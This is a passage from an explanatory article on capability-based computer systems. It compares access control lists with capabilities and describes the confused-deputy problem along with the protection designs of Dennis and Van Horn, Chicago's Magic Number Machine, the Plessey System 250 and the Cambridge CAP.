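# Capability machines and operating systems: how they worked and why they stayed marginal

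## Two ways to decide what a program may do

In computing, a capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a file, a block of memory, a printer or another program, combined with the right to use that object in stated ways. In a capability system, a program can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities. Universities and manufacturers, including IBM and Intel, built such systems between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, but most stayed marginal. Unix and Windows, which did spread, mostly determine what a program may do by checking which user is running it.

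This difference determines how much harm a program can do if it has a bug or a malicious author.

### Permission by identity

Windows is an example of the usual method. When someone logs on, the system checks the account name and password, then creates an access token, which records the account, the groups it belongs to and its special privileges. Every process (a running program) that works for that user gets a copy of the token, according to Microsoft's *Parts of the Access Control Model*. Each file or other protected object can have an access control list, which records which users may do what with it. To open a file, a program passes the file's name to the system. The system then searches the file's list for entries that match the accounts and groups in the token, as Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* describes. Each entry allows or denies particular kinds of access. If an object has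 no list, the system grants the request.

This check doesn't depend on what the program is for. A word processor and a card game started by the same person carry the same token, so both can open the same files. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), use Solitaire as an example. The game needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save its state to a file that the player picks. But on every widely deployed operating system of the time, it ran with all of the player's authority. It could have searched the player's email and sold the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules. The operating systems were working as specified, and the specifications faithfully followed the accepted model of access control, so Miller and Shapiro blame that model and the way of thinking that goes with it.

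Under the principle of least authority, a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Solitaire, for example, would have access only to the window, the input and one file.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the opposite condition ambient authority. This is permission a program can use without presenting a reference for it, because of the user or account it runs under. The paper's example is "open", the Unix call for opening a file. The program supplies a name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program ever selecting a credential to go with it. The paper compares this to a building with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself if it recognizes a worthy person in front of it.

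Miller and colleagues give a practical reason why access control lists contain people instead of programs. A list has to refer to its subjects by name, and whoever edits it has to know which names are current. An administrator can keep track of a firm's employees, but processes appear and vanish all day, so designers fell back on user accounts, which change slowly. Administrators sometimes create an account for one particular program, but every running copy of that program then shares the account, whatever job each copy is doing.

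### Permission by reference

A capability is a data structure that combines an identifier for one object with a set of access rights to it, such as "read only". Levy (1984) describes this basic form in *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, the opening chapter of *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, which surveys most of the early designs. Each program has a list of capabilities, known as a C-list, and refers to an object by its position in the list. To add a record to a file, for example, a program calls the write operation and gives the file's position, say 4. The system looks at entry 4, which identifies the file and shows whether writing is allowed, so it doesn't need to look up the user.

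This works only if programs cannot invent entries. A program that could alter the bits of a capability could change its identifier and rights, and so reach any object in the machine. Therefore, only the operating system or the hardware writes to the list. Programs can still ask the system to create an object and give them a capability for it, to copy a capability with fewer rights, or to pass one to another program.

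A protection domain is the set of objects and rights available to a piece of code while it runs. In a conventional system, Levy points out, every procedure (subroutine) in a program runs in the same domain, with access to all the memory and files of the process. A capability system can give each procedure its own list of objects and rights. A sorting routine would then have access to only one of its caller's objects, the array it has to sort. If a bug sent the routine past the end of the array, the hardware could catch the error before the routine overwrote another variable. If the routine were faulty, programmers could use its list to identify every object it might have damaged.

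In a capability system, least authority can apply to units much smaller than a user or even a program, such as a single routine. Whether it does depends on the programmers, because a careless one can give every routine all of the program's capabilities.

### One table, read two ways

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, supplied the standard picture for comparing the two methods, the access matrix. It has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and each cell holds the permitted operations. Here is a small one from Miller and colleagues, with users as the domains and three Unix files as the objects:

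| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | read | write | none |
| **Bob** | read | none | read |
| **Carol** | read | write | read |

Each column is an access control list. The list for /etc/motd belongs with the file and has two entries, which let Bob and Carol read it. Each row is a C-list. Alice's belongs with her and has two capabilities, one for reading /etc/passwd and one for writing /u/markm/foo. Most cells are empty in a real system, so storing the full table would be wasteful. As alternatives, Lampson describes attaching the information to the domains or to the objects.

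The table holds the same information under both methods, and people have argued at length over whether that makes them equivalent. But the table doesn't show how a program refers to a file. With access control lists, a program that Alice runs can name /etc/motd, or any other file, and the system refuses the request if she lacks permission. With capabilities, a program that lacks permission cannot even name the file, because it would need a capability to refer to it.

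The table also understates what people can do together. Alice has no permission to read /etc/motd, but Bob does, and she learns its contents if he sends her a copy. Miller and Shapiro therefore separate permission, which covers what a program may do to an object directly, from authority, which includes effects it can cause through others. A designer who wants to limit damage has to consider authority, which the table alone does not determine.

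Levy compares the two approaches to ways a bank could control access to a safe deposit box. Carla keeps her valuables in the box and wants a few friends to have access. The bank can keep a list of approved people, but then it must guard the list and check everyone's identity, and Carla must visit the bank to add a name. Or it can give Carla keys to hand to her friends, and then it only has to let keyholders into the vault. If she falls out with a friend, she can have a name struck off the list, but if she gave the friend a key, she can ask for it back and may never find out whether the friend made a copy. Taking back access therefore looks like a weakness of capabilities, though how far the comparison with metal keys holds is disputed.

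Conventional systems already contain something close to a capability. Lampson notes that many check a user's right to a file once, when the program opens it, and then give the program a token for all later reads and writes. In Unix the token is a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. Miller and colleagues rate file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities. Unix is still an ambient system because, to get a descriptor in the first place, a program can ask for any file by name and the system grants the request based on the user's account.

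### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is Hardy's short article *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The story is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers and whose operating system protected files much as Unix does.

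The compiler was a file called FORT in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff later had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Ordinary customers had no right to write in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory no matter who ran it.

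SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler called the operating system to open the file by that name for writing. Because the compiler had a license for SYSX, the operating system opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

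(Many retellings, including the one by Miller and colleagues, give the compiler its special permission in order to write the bills. In Hardy's version the compiler had no business with BILL at all, which makes the accident a little worse.)

It is hard to say what the compiler's developers should have done. They could have made it reject file names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output to another directory. They could not have made it reject SYSX in particular, because that name did not exist when they wrote the debugging code, and someone with proper access to the directory might legitimately want output there. A check for the name BILL would have protected only one sensitive file. Hardy observes that the code was correct when the developers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff granted the license, and to notice this the staff would have had to examine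 every place where the compiler wrote a file.

He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The customer authorized it to write the customer's output, and its license authorized it to write the statistics. When it asked to open a file, it could not indicate which authority it meant to use, and the operating system accepted either. He called the compiler a "confused deputy" because a deputy is a program that acts with authority from more than one source, and this one mixed them up.

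Tymshare tried to fix the problem within the existing scheme. It added a system call for "switching hats", so that the compiler could request a file explicitly on the customer's authority. A request to write BILL would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the new call did not cover kinds of authority other than access to files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had been growing with every special case, and took fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them out.

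In a capability system, the staff give the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that is to receive it. The compiler writes its statistics through the staff's capability and the debugging output through the customer's. A customer who knows that BILL exists still cannot get the compiler to overwrite it, because the compiler accepts only capabilities, not file names, and he has no capability for BILL. If he did have one that allowed writing, he could damage the file himself without the compiler.

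The repair also reduces the customer's risk. Under Tymshare's scheme, the compiler ran with the customer's full authority, so a malicious compiler could have read or destroyed his other files. Hardy mentions this as the companion problem, the Trojan horse. A compiler that receives capabilities only for its source file and its output file can't reach the customer's other files.

The example does not prove that capability programs are safe. Miller and colleagues point out that a program could hold separate capabilities for separate purposes and still try each in turn until one worked, which would bring back the confusion. But capabilities do let a programmer keep the two kinds of authority apart, which the file names at Tymshare did not allow.

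Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic and had worked on its capability system, KeyKOS. He reports that his colleagues had feared capabilities would take up most of the machine's storage, but that their systems usually came out smaller than comparable ones with access lists, with excellent performance as "a pleasant extra". He gives no measurements in the article, so these claims about his own product rest on his word. His argument about the compiler doesn't need measurements, because a reader can check each step of it.

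### The systems that tried it

Hardy's article came more than twenty years after the idea. These are the main designs, with Levy's dates of design or introduction for those up to 1981, and the dates of published descriptions for KeyKOS and EROS:

- 1966: Dennis and Van Horn's design at MIT, which introduced the concept of a capability
- 1967: the University of Chicago's Magic Number Machine, the first design for capability hardware
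- 1968: CAL-TSS, an operating system at Berkeley
- 1969: the Plessey System 250, a British machine and the first capability computer on the market
- 1970: the CAP computer at Cambridge University
- 1971: Hydra, an operating system for multiprocessors at Carnegie-Mellon
- 1978: the IBM System/38, a business computer
- 1981: the Intel iAPX 432, a microprocessor
- 1985: KeyKOS, the operating system that Hardy worked on
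- 1999: EROS, a later operating system that its designers presented as a fast capability system

Several of these systems were well funded and built by able engineers, and they addressed a real fault. Most customers still ended up with machines on which a card game can read the user's mail. Why did the systems that grant programs less authority lose?

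## The 1966 design of Dennis and Van Horn

Capabilities came out of work on time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1965) described operations that such a machine could offer to programs, and introduced the word "capability" for the references these operations use. Both worked at Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing research program. They presented the paper in August 1965, but it is usually dated 1966 because it appeared in a journal in March of that year.

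Dennis and Van Horn gave SABRE as one example of a shared machine. It was the American Airlines system that connected ticket agents in different places to one central file of passenger records. On such a machine, different people's programs use the same memory and processors, so the system has to prevent one from damaging another. It can't isolate them completely, because they often need the same data or procedures, and separate copies would waste memory and soon become inconsistent. So the system needs a way to give a program access to particular pieces of memory for particular uses.

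### Segments and C-lists

In the design, memory consists of segments, which are blocks of words that each have their own length and that programs address as units. A program refers to a word by a pair of numbers, [i, a]. The first, called the index number, is the position of the segment's capability in the program's C-list, and the second is the word's position in the segment. So [5, 200] means word 200 of the segment that entry 5 in the C-list refers to. The same pair would usually mean a different word in a program with a different C-list.

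The rights in a segment capability take one of five forms, which the paper calls access indicators:

| Indicator | Run as code | Read as data | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | yes | no | no |
| **R** | no | yes | no |
| **XR** | yes | yes | no |
| **RW** | no | yes | yes |
| **XRW** | yes | yes | yes |

(Code under the X indicator can still read constants stored inside its own segment.)

Every capability also has an ownership indicator, O for owned or N for not owned. The owner of a segment can delete it and grant or deny other programs access to it. C-lists also hold capabilities for things other than memory, such as input and output devices.

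Dennis and Van Horn suggested identifying each object by a unique code, which the system would assign when it created the object. They advised against identifying a segment by its hardware address, because the system has to move segments between main memory, drums and disks. They credited the idea of the C-list to the "program reference table" of the Burroughs B5000, a commercial computer of the early 1960s.

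A running program may consist of several processes, each executing its own sequence of instructions. When a process starts another with the "fork" operation, the new one uses the same C-list. Dennis and Van Horn define a computation as the set of processes that share one C-list. Two processes with separate lists belong to separate computations, even if the lists have the same contents.

In this design, a "principal" is an individual or group that the system charges for its use of memory and processing time. Each user of Project MAC's machine was a principal, and a team that maintained a programming language could be one too. An airline's ticket agents were not principals, because they only sent requests to procedures that other people maintained.

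Whenever the system starts a computation for a principal, it puts an owned capability for that principal's root directory into the C-list. This directory leads to all the principal's permanent objects, so a program that a user starts in the ordinary way can reach everything the user owns, much as on Unix. A program gets less access only if someone runs it inside a smaller protection domain.

### Supervising another computation

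Dennis and Van Horn wanted smaller domains mainly for debugging. A program under test is likely to be faulty, and it shouldn't be able to destroy the user's files or the debugger. So the debugger runs it as an "inferior" computation with its own C-list, which starts empty. The debugger can grant copies of its own capabilities to the inferior, but only with the same access or less.

Suppose a booking program owns a segment of seat records, and its programmers want to try out a new program that counts empty seats. The booking program creates an inferior computation with the "create sphere" operation and grants it two capabilities, one for reading the seat records and one for executing the new code. The two C-lists might then look like this:

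| Entry | Booking program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | its own code, X | seat records, R |
| **2** | counting code, X | counting code, X |
| **3** | seat records, RW, owned | empty |
| **4** | control of the inferior computation | empty |

The booking program addresses word 20 of the seat records as [3, 20], and the counting program addresses it as [1, 20]. When the booking program writes to [3, 20], the system looks at entry 3 of that program's list, finds RW, checks that the segment is long enough to include word 20, and allows the write. The counting program can read the new value immediately, because both programs' lists refer to the same segment.

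Now a bug makes the counting program try to write to [1, 20]. Entry 1 of its list allows only reading, so the attempt is a "sphere violation" and the word keeps its value. A write to [3, 20] would also fail, because the list has nothing at entry 3.

After a violation, the system suspends the faulty process and starts a new process in the booking program's computation, at an instruction that the booking program chose in advance. The new process receives a number that identifies the violation and a capability for the suspended process. The capability lets it read and change that process's registers and resume it, but not switch it to a different C-list. The booking program can also stop every process in the inferior computation, examine that computation's C-list, or remove a capability from the list with "ungrant".

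Exceptions from division by zero and undefined instructions go to the parent in the same way. The system itself handles hardware faults and fetches segments from disk when needed.

If both programs had RW, access rights would not stop them from updating the same record simultaneously and garbling it. The design therefore includes a lock, a single bit that a process sets before an update and clears afterwards. Other processes wait while the bit is set. The lock works only if every program follows this convention, so Dennis and Van Horn proposed protected entry points for programs that might not.

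### Calling code that has different rights

Suppose many computations use one routine to update a database. The routine needs permission to write to the data, but its callers must not have that permission, or one faulty caller could corrupt the data for everyone. So the C-list has to change when the routine starts running. The callers also have to start the routine at a proper entry point, because a jump into the middle could also corrupt the data.

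To arrange this, the routine's owner creates an entry capability, which specifies the instructions at which callers may start the routine and points to the owner's C-list. Other computations can hold the entry capability without gaining access to anything on that list.

To call a protected procedure, a program executes "enter" and supplies the entry capability, an entry point and one capability as an argument. The system suspends the caller and starts a new process that uses the procedure's C-list. The system adds two capabilities to that C-list, one for the suspended caller and one that duplicates the argument. When the procedure finishes, it reactivates the caller, which still has its original C-list.

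Levy points out that this protects both sides. The caller can't reach the routine's private data, and the routine gets access only to the object the caller passed. If the caller needs to pass more, the argument can be a directory of capabilities. Tymshare's compiler could have worked this way, holding the statistics file on its own C-list and taking the customer's output file as the argument.

But the paper's example of a user calling a programming system is much less strict. The user obtains a capability for the top of his entire file hierarchy and passes it to the programming system, which looks up whatever it needs. This is meant to make file names work properly, but it gives the programming system far more access than one compilation requires.

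### Keeping objects between sessions

A C-list belongs to a computation, so the design provides directories where users can keep capabilities after they log off. Each item in a directory pairs a name with a capability, which can be for a segment, a device, an entry point or another directory. The "place" operation puts a capability into a directory, and "acquire" copies one from a directory to the C-list. A file is just a segment that lasts a long time, not a separate kind of object.

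Directories also kept file references working when users shared programs. Project MAC's existing system distinguished between users' files by adding the user's name to the front of each file name. If a borrowed program referred to a file by its short name, the system would add the borrower's name instead of the author's, and might find an unrelated file or none. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a program looked up names relative to a directory for which it held a capability. The author could then lend a whole directory, and the references inside it would still work.

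The "release" operation removes a capability from a C-list, and "remove" takes an item out of a directory. Neither destroys the object if capabilities for it remain elsewhere. "Delete", which only the owner can use, destroys the object, and any later attempt to use a capability for it is a sphere violation. In one of the paper's examples, a library removes an obsolete subroutine from its directories while three users are still running it, and the subroutine continues to exist until all three have given it up.

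This makes revocation awkward. A parent can take a capability back from an inferior computation, but a lender cannot recall one from an unrelated computation without deleting the object for everyone.

Sharing between users depends partly on identity. Each directory item is marked either private or free. Any computation can name a principal and receive a capability for that principal's root directory, which it doesn't own. It can then acquire any item it reaches through a path of free items. This is a form of ambient authority, since knowing a name is enough to gain access.

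For more selective sharing, the borrower calls a routine that belongs to the lender. The routine can look up which principal owns the calling computation and, if that principal is allowed access, put a capability into the caller's C-list. So the lender can use something like an access control list to decide whether to lend, but the borrower then uses the object through a capability. The first capability design combined the two methods, and users who wanted least authority had to arrange it themselves.

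### What the paper left open

Dennis and Van Horn described the operations that programs could use and deliberately left out how the system would carry them out internally. They acknowledged that the set was incomplete. For example, it gave programs no way to change the length of a segment or specify special scheduling needs.

Building the system posed harder problems. Every reference to memory goes through a C-list, and a machine that looked up the list in software each time would be very slow. Every protected call creates a new process. Dennis and Van Horn considered this mechanism "reasonably efficient" but gave no measurements. The system also has to detect when the last capability for an object has disappeared. Otherwise, as Levy notes, storage will eventually fill up with objects that nobody can use. It must also store capabilities on disk without letting anyone alter them.

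### The first attempts to build it

The first attempt to implement the design was at MIT, on a PDP-1, a small computer that Digital Equipment Corporation, its manufacturer, had donated in 1961. Dennis set out the plans in *Computer Research*, a progress report that his group wrote before the paper appeared in print. Each computation would have a list of 64 capabilities, and one computation could supervise another. For file storage, users would normally bring their programs on a small reel of tape and take the tape home afterwards.

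According to Levy, the finished system had about 12,000 words of memory and supported five typewriters. It kept each process's C-list at the beginning of that process's memory, where programs could neither read nor change it. Because it used capabilities only for fairly large resources such as terminals, tapes and drums, and not to control each memory reference, it avoided the hardest speed problem.

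The PDP-1 system also improved on the original design. A routine that manages separate objects for several users needs to know which object a caller has the right to use. The system let the routine put a six-bit number into each entry capability it issued. When a caller used the capability, the routine received the number and could find the corresponding object. Six bits were enough for only 64 objects, but the system had few users. Students used it until the mid-1970s, so the basic operations evidently worked on a small scale.

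The University of Chicago's project, which began in 1967, was much more ambitious. Its Magic Number Machine was to provide a general computing service for the university's Institute for Computer Research and would check capabilities in hardware. The design had sixteen registers for data and six for capabilities, and it kept capabilities and data in separate segments. Programs could move capabilities between capability registers and capability segments, but could not do arithmetic on them or otherwise alter their bits.

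To read a word, a program loaded the segment's capability into a register. The read instruction then specified the register and the word's position in the segment. The hardware added the position to the segment's starting address and checked that the result lay within the segment, that the capability allowed reading, and that the segment was in main memory. A program could reuse a loaded capability for many references without looking it up in a list again.

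Levy identifies some drawbacks of this approach. The capability contained the segment's actual address in memory, which Dennis and Van Horn had advised against. If the system moved the segment, it had to find and correct every capability for it. The designers also made protected calls faster by protecting only the called routine. The caller couldn't reach the routine's private objects, but the routine could use all of the caller's objects, so a malicious routine could read or destroy its caller's data.

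The machine was never finished. The project ran out of funding, and the designs went to other groups, including one at Berkeley that used some of them in the CAL-TSS operating system.

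## Memory addressed through capabilities: Plessey System 250 and Cambridge CAP

The Chicago project also led to two British machines. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University visited it and described capabilities in a 1968 book on time-sharing. He sent a draft to Jack Cotton at Plessey, a manufacturer that was designing a computer for telephone exchanges. Cotton added capabilities to the design, as Levy describes in *The Plessey System 250*, another chapter of his survey. In 1970 Wilkes and his colleague Roger Needham started work on their own capability computer, the CAP.

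Both machines worked, and both used capabilities to control every ordinary reference to memory, which MIT's PDP-1 system had not attempted.

### How the hardware prevents forgery

A conventional processor with memory protection has special registers that hold the starting address and length of each segment a program may use. A program that could load these registers freely could reach all of memory, so the processor lets them be changed only in a privileged mode reserved for the operating system.

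On a capability machine any program may load the registers, but only with genuine capabilities. The alternative is to restrict which programs may load them. Wilkes and Needham (1979), in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System*, compare the two methods to guarding a gun's ammunition and letting only trusted people load the gun. Either precaution prevents unauthorized firing if it is strictly enforced.

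To stop programs from forging capabilities, the hardware has to distinguish a capability from an ordinary number with the same bits. Plessey and Cambridge both did this by keeping capabilities and data in separate segments, as Chicago had planned to. The right to read or write data in a segment is distinct from the right to read or write capabilities in it. A program can work out the bits of a capability for someone else's file and store them in a data segment, but the hardware won't load a capability from there. The program can't put the bits into a capability segment either, because its arithmetic instructions need the right to write data, and it doesn't have that right for a capability segment.

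Some part of the system has to break this rule, or nobody could create a capability. In the CAP, one highly trusted procedure has both kinds of access to the same segment, so it can write a number there as data, and other programs can use that number as a capability. Wilkes and Needham compare it to the Royal Mint, which may legally do what would be forgery if done by anyone else.

The alternative is tagged memory, in which every word has an extra bit that marks it as a capability or data. When a program copies a word from an arithmetic register to memory, the hardware sets the bit to 0. When a program loads a capability register, the hardware checks that the bit is 1. Capabilities and data can then share a segment, so a procedure can keep its capabilities next to its code, and the system has fewer small segments to manage.

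Wilkes and Needham considered tags but rejected them. They thought that if capabilities were scattered through memory, the system would need long scans to find them whenever it saved them to disk or destroyed the objects they referred to. They also disliked the cost of the extra bit, because they expected memory to become the most expensive part of a computer. One bit on a 32-bit word adds only about 3 percent, so the first objection seems stronger. They conceded that someone might find an elegant way to avoid the scans. CHERI, a processor design from the 2010s, does use tags.

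### A computer for telephone exchanges

The System 250 was the first working computer with capability hardware. *Architectural Features of System 250* (England, 1972) describes it as part of a telephone switching program that Plessey undertook with the N.R.D.C., a British public body that financed new technology. *Plessey System 250 ICC Papers 1972* (Cosserat, Hamer-Hodges and colleagues, 1972) also mentions message switching and the control of radar systems.

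A telephone exchange has to keep working even during repairs, so engineers had to be able to test, modify and upgrade the machine without turning it off. Plessey's goal was an average of 50 years between failures. The design therefore allowed up to eight processors to share up to eight memory modules, each with up to 64K (about 65,000) 24-bit words. If one processor failed, any other could take over its work.

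But when processors share memory, a faulty one can overwrite data that belongs to a healthy one. Plessey's designers used capabilities mainly to limit such damage, whether the fault was in hardware or software. Each process could reach only the segments its job required, so an error would either stay within those segments or cause an illegal access that the hardware would catch. Malicious users were a minor concern because the machine ran one company's programs.

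Each processor has eight registers for data and eight for capabilities. A program keeps its capabilities in capability segments and must copy one into a register before it can use the segment that the capability refers to. The capability has a different form in each place:

| Where it is | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability segment** | 24 bits | access rights and an index into the System Capability Table |
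| **Capability register** | 48 bits | access rights, the segment's starting address (base) and its size (limit) |

All the processors share the System Capability Table, which has one entry for each segment in use. The possible rights are execute code, read data, write data, read capabilities, write capabilities and enter, which is used for protected procedure calls.

Suppose a program in an exchange keeps a record of current calls in a segment of 300 words that starts at address 5,000. Its capability for this segment gives it the right to read and write data, with the index 70. To use the segment, the program executes the instruction LOAD CAPABILITY, which works as follows:

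1. The program specifies a capability register that already refers to the capability segment, the position of the capability within that segment, and the register it wants to load.
2. The hardware reads the capability and finds the index, 70.
3. It looks up entry 70 of the System Capability Table, which contains the base 5,000, the length 300, a checksum and some flags.
4. It fills the chosen register with the rights from the capability and the base and limit from the table.
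5. It saves the index in a data structure called the Process Dump Stack, because the register has no room for it.

If the program later copies the capability back to memory with STORE CAPABILITY, the hardware rebuilds the short form from the saved index and the rights.

Now the program can read word 12 of the call records, much as on the Chicago machine. The hardware adds the offset, 12, to the base to get the address 5,012, and checks the limit and the rights. An offset can include a number from a data register, so a bug might produce an offset of 612. The hardware would then stop the access, because the segment has only 300 words.

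A second program that prepares statistics can have a capability with the same index but only the right to read. Both capabilities lead to entry 70 in the table. To move the segment to address 9,000, the operating system changes the base in that entry and corrects any capability registers that still contain the old address. Other processors can't use the entry until the change is complete. The operating system doesn't have to find every capability for the segment, as it would have on the Chicago machine.

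This arrangement can make a one-bit error more damaging, which matters in a machine built for reliability. Levy notes that on an ordinary computer with virtual memory, a one-bit error in transmitting an address will probably affect only the process that used it. The same error in a capability can make it refer to a segment belonging to any process. All the hardware that stores or transfers capabilities therefore needs careful error checking.

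### An operating system without a privileged mode

The System 250 has no privileged mode at all. Its operating system protects itself with protected procedures, which any other program can also create.

The programmer of a protected subsystem sets up a Central Capability Block, a capability segment that lists the subsystem's code and data. Other programs receive an enter capability for the block. Like Dennis and Van Horn's entry capability, it lets them call any procedure that the block lists.

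To call a procedure, a program executes CALL with the enter capability and the procedure's position in the block. The hardware saves the caller's place in its code on the Process Dump Stack, along with capability registers C6 and C7. C6 refers to the caller's Central Capability Block and C7 to its code. It then loads C6 with a capability for reading the subsystem's block and C7 with one for the code of the requested procedure. RETURN restores the old values. During the call, the same process runs in a different protection domain, whereas Dennis and Van Horn's design created a new process for each such call.

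The operating system uses this method for files. Each file has its own Central Capability Block, which holds capabilities for the file's data and for the procedures that work on files. All files share one copy of these procedures. A program with an enter capability for a file can request operations on it but can't access the data directly. Programmers can add a new type of object in the same way, without changing the operating system.

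The call doesn't completely separate the caller from the procedure. Capability registers C0 to C4 keep their contents during CALL and RETURN, because this is a fast way to pass arguments and results. If the caller accidentally leaves a capability in one of them, the procedure can use it, and the caller can use any that the procedure leaves behind. Either side can clear the registers first, but its programmer has to remember to do so. Like Chicago's capability machine, this one gave up some protection to make calls faster.

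Input and output need no special instructions because a device's control registers have memory addresses. A program needs a capability for those addresses to operate the device, and the operating system gives each device's capability to one driver process.

### Capabilities on disk

Programs on the System 250 can use a segment the same way whether it is in main memory or on disk. If it is on disk, trying to use it causes a trap (an automatic switch to the operating system), and the operating system fetches it.

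The System Capability Table would become enormous if it had an entry for every segment on disk, so the operating system reuses the entries of segments that have been idle for a long time. Suppose the call records move to disk and entry 70 is reused for another program's data. The statistics program still has a capability with the index 70, so it could read that data.

To prevent this, the system stores capabilities on disk in a different format. A capability in memory, which Plessey called "inform", contains a table index. A capability on disk, or "outform", contains the segment's unique disk address. When the operating system moves a capability segment to disk, it converts every capability in the segment to outform. When it brings the segment back, it converts them to inform again, perhaps with new indexes. It doesn't reuse entry 70 until no capability in memory contains that index.

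A background program called the garbage collector periodically searches the capabilities in memory and on disk. If no capability in memory uses a table entry, the collector frees the entry. If no capability anywhere refers to an object, the collector deletes the object, since no program could use it again. This solves a problem that Dennis and Van Horn had left open.

Levy gives no failure rates for installed machines, so we can't tell from his account whether Plessey met its 50-year reliability target. He reports that British military communications systems were still using the System 250 in 1984, and he attributes whatever success the machine had to its simplicity, which came from designing it for one limited job.

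### One instruction on the CAP

The CAP was a research machine, built to find out how finely a general-purpose computer could divide access to memory. Its builders intended each module of a program to have access to exactly the data it needed. *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* (Needham and Walker, 1977) adds that access to one area of memory should never imply access to another. A segment could be as short as a single word. People inside and outside the research group used the computer and its operating system from 1976.

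Programs on the CAP don't load capability registers. An instruction specifies where the capability is, and the machine does the rest. Needham and Walker's example is an instruction that adds a number from memory to the accumulator, the register that holds the running result:

XADDS 4/3/26

In an address made up of the numbers 4, 3 and 26, the 4 is the number of a capability segment, the 3 is the position of a capability in it, and the 26 is the position of a word in the segment that capability refers to. A process can use up to 16 capability segments at a time, each holding up to 256 capabilities, but the operating system needed only six of these segments.

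The capability at 4/3 points to an entry in the Process Resource List, rather than containing a memory address or an index into a table for the whole machine. The list covers everything this one process could use. The entry in turn points to a capability that belongs to the parent process.

The CAP's processes form a tree. At the top is the Master Coordinator, which shares out the processor's time among the processes below it. Only its own resource list, the Master Resource List, contains real memory addresses. For an ordinary user's process, one level down, the machine has to read four items to find word 26. With invented numbers, they might be these:

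| Item | Where the segment starts | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability at 4/3** | 100 words into the area below | 50 | read |
| **Entry in the Process Resource List** | 0 words into the area below | 1,000 | read, write |
| **Master Coordinator's capability** | 3,000 words into the area below | 1,000 | read, write |
| **Entry in the Master Resource List** | address 40,000 | 20,000 | read, write |

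The machine adds the starting points to get the segment's starting address, 43,100. The segment is 50 words long, and the program may only read it, because each item in the chain can reduce access but not increase it. Word 26 is at address 43,126.

This lets a parent process control its children without any special privilege. It can write anything into a child's resource list, because the machine interprets each entry through the parent's own capabilities. A made-up entry either leads to something the parent could already use or causes an error. The CAP therefore needs no privileged mode either.

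The chain also helps with moving segments to disk. Every user's reference to a segment goes through a single capability held by the Master Coordinator. When the system moves the segment out of memory, it alters that capability so that the next attempt to use the segment causes a trap.

But four extra memory references for every useful one would make the machine very slow. The CAP therefore has a capability unit, a small fast store for the results of up to 64 such calculations. For XADDS 4/3/26, the unit looks for an entry that matches 4/3. If it finds one, it checks the access and the length, adds 26 to the starting address and goes to memory directly. If it doesn't, the processor's microprogram (the built-in code that carries out its instructions) follows the chain, stores the result in the unit and retries the instruction.

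A call to another procedure doesn't clear the unit, so entries for the caller's segments can stay there, hidden, until the procedure returns. But the unit must also hold entries for the capability segments and resource lists that the chain passes through. Levy's chapter on the machine, *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, concludes that 64 registers would be too few for a tree with many levels.

### Calling a procedure on the CAP

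Programs copy capabilities with MOVECAP, which makes an exact copy, or REFINE, which can make one that covers only part of the segment or gives fewer rights. A program that can read and write a table of 1,000 words can use REFINE to give a sorting procedure read access to ten of them.

A protected procedure has up to three capability segments of its own. The P segment holds capabilities for its code, which all processes can share, the I segment for its workspace in the current process, and the R segment for the particular object it manages. To call the procedure, the caller puts the capabilities it is passing as arguments into its N (new argument) segment and executes ENTER with an enter capability. The hardware then replaces the caller's P, I and R segments with the procedure's, and the caller's N segment becomes the procedure's A (argument) segment. RETURN reverses these changes.

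The procedure receives only the capabilities that the caller put into the N segment, so the CAP avoids the accidental leaks through Plessey's registers. However, every procedure in a process can also use the capabilities in another segment, G, which stays the same for the life of the process.

A file directory on the CAP is a protected procedure whose R segment gives access to the list of file names. All directories share the same code. The user's enter capability for a directory includes bits that specify which operations are allowed, such as adding or retrieving an item. With REFINE, the user can make a copy of this capability that allows only retrieval and pass it to an untrusted program. The program can then fetch files by name but can't remove any.

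The whole operating system consists of protected procedures, which the hardware treats the same as a user's, but some are far more powerful than others. A procedure called ECPROC can read and write a process's resource list and capability segments as ordinary data, so it can create capabilities. An error in it could defeat the protection of the entire system, so the builders still had to trust some code completely, even though they had removed the privileged mode.

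The two machines differ most in where a capability has a meaning:

| | Plessey System 250 | Cambridge CAP |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | telephone exchanges and other real-time control | research on memory protection |
| **Capability registers** | 8, which programs load | 64, which the machine loads |
| **A capability in memory points to** | a table for the whole system | a list for one process |
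| **Copying a capability to another process** | it keeps its meaning | the system must add an entry to the receiver's list |
| **Arguments of a protected call** | in shared registers | in a separate segment |

### What the CAP's builders learned

The process tree was the builders' biggest disappointment. They had wanted, for example, to let the teacher of a programming course divide a share of the computer among the students without help from the people who ran the machine. The teacher's process would coordinate the students' processes just as the Master Coordinator did for everyone. The microprogram allowed any number of levels, but the operating system used only two, the Master Coordinator and the processes directly below it.

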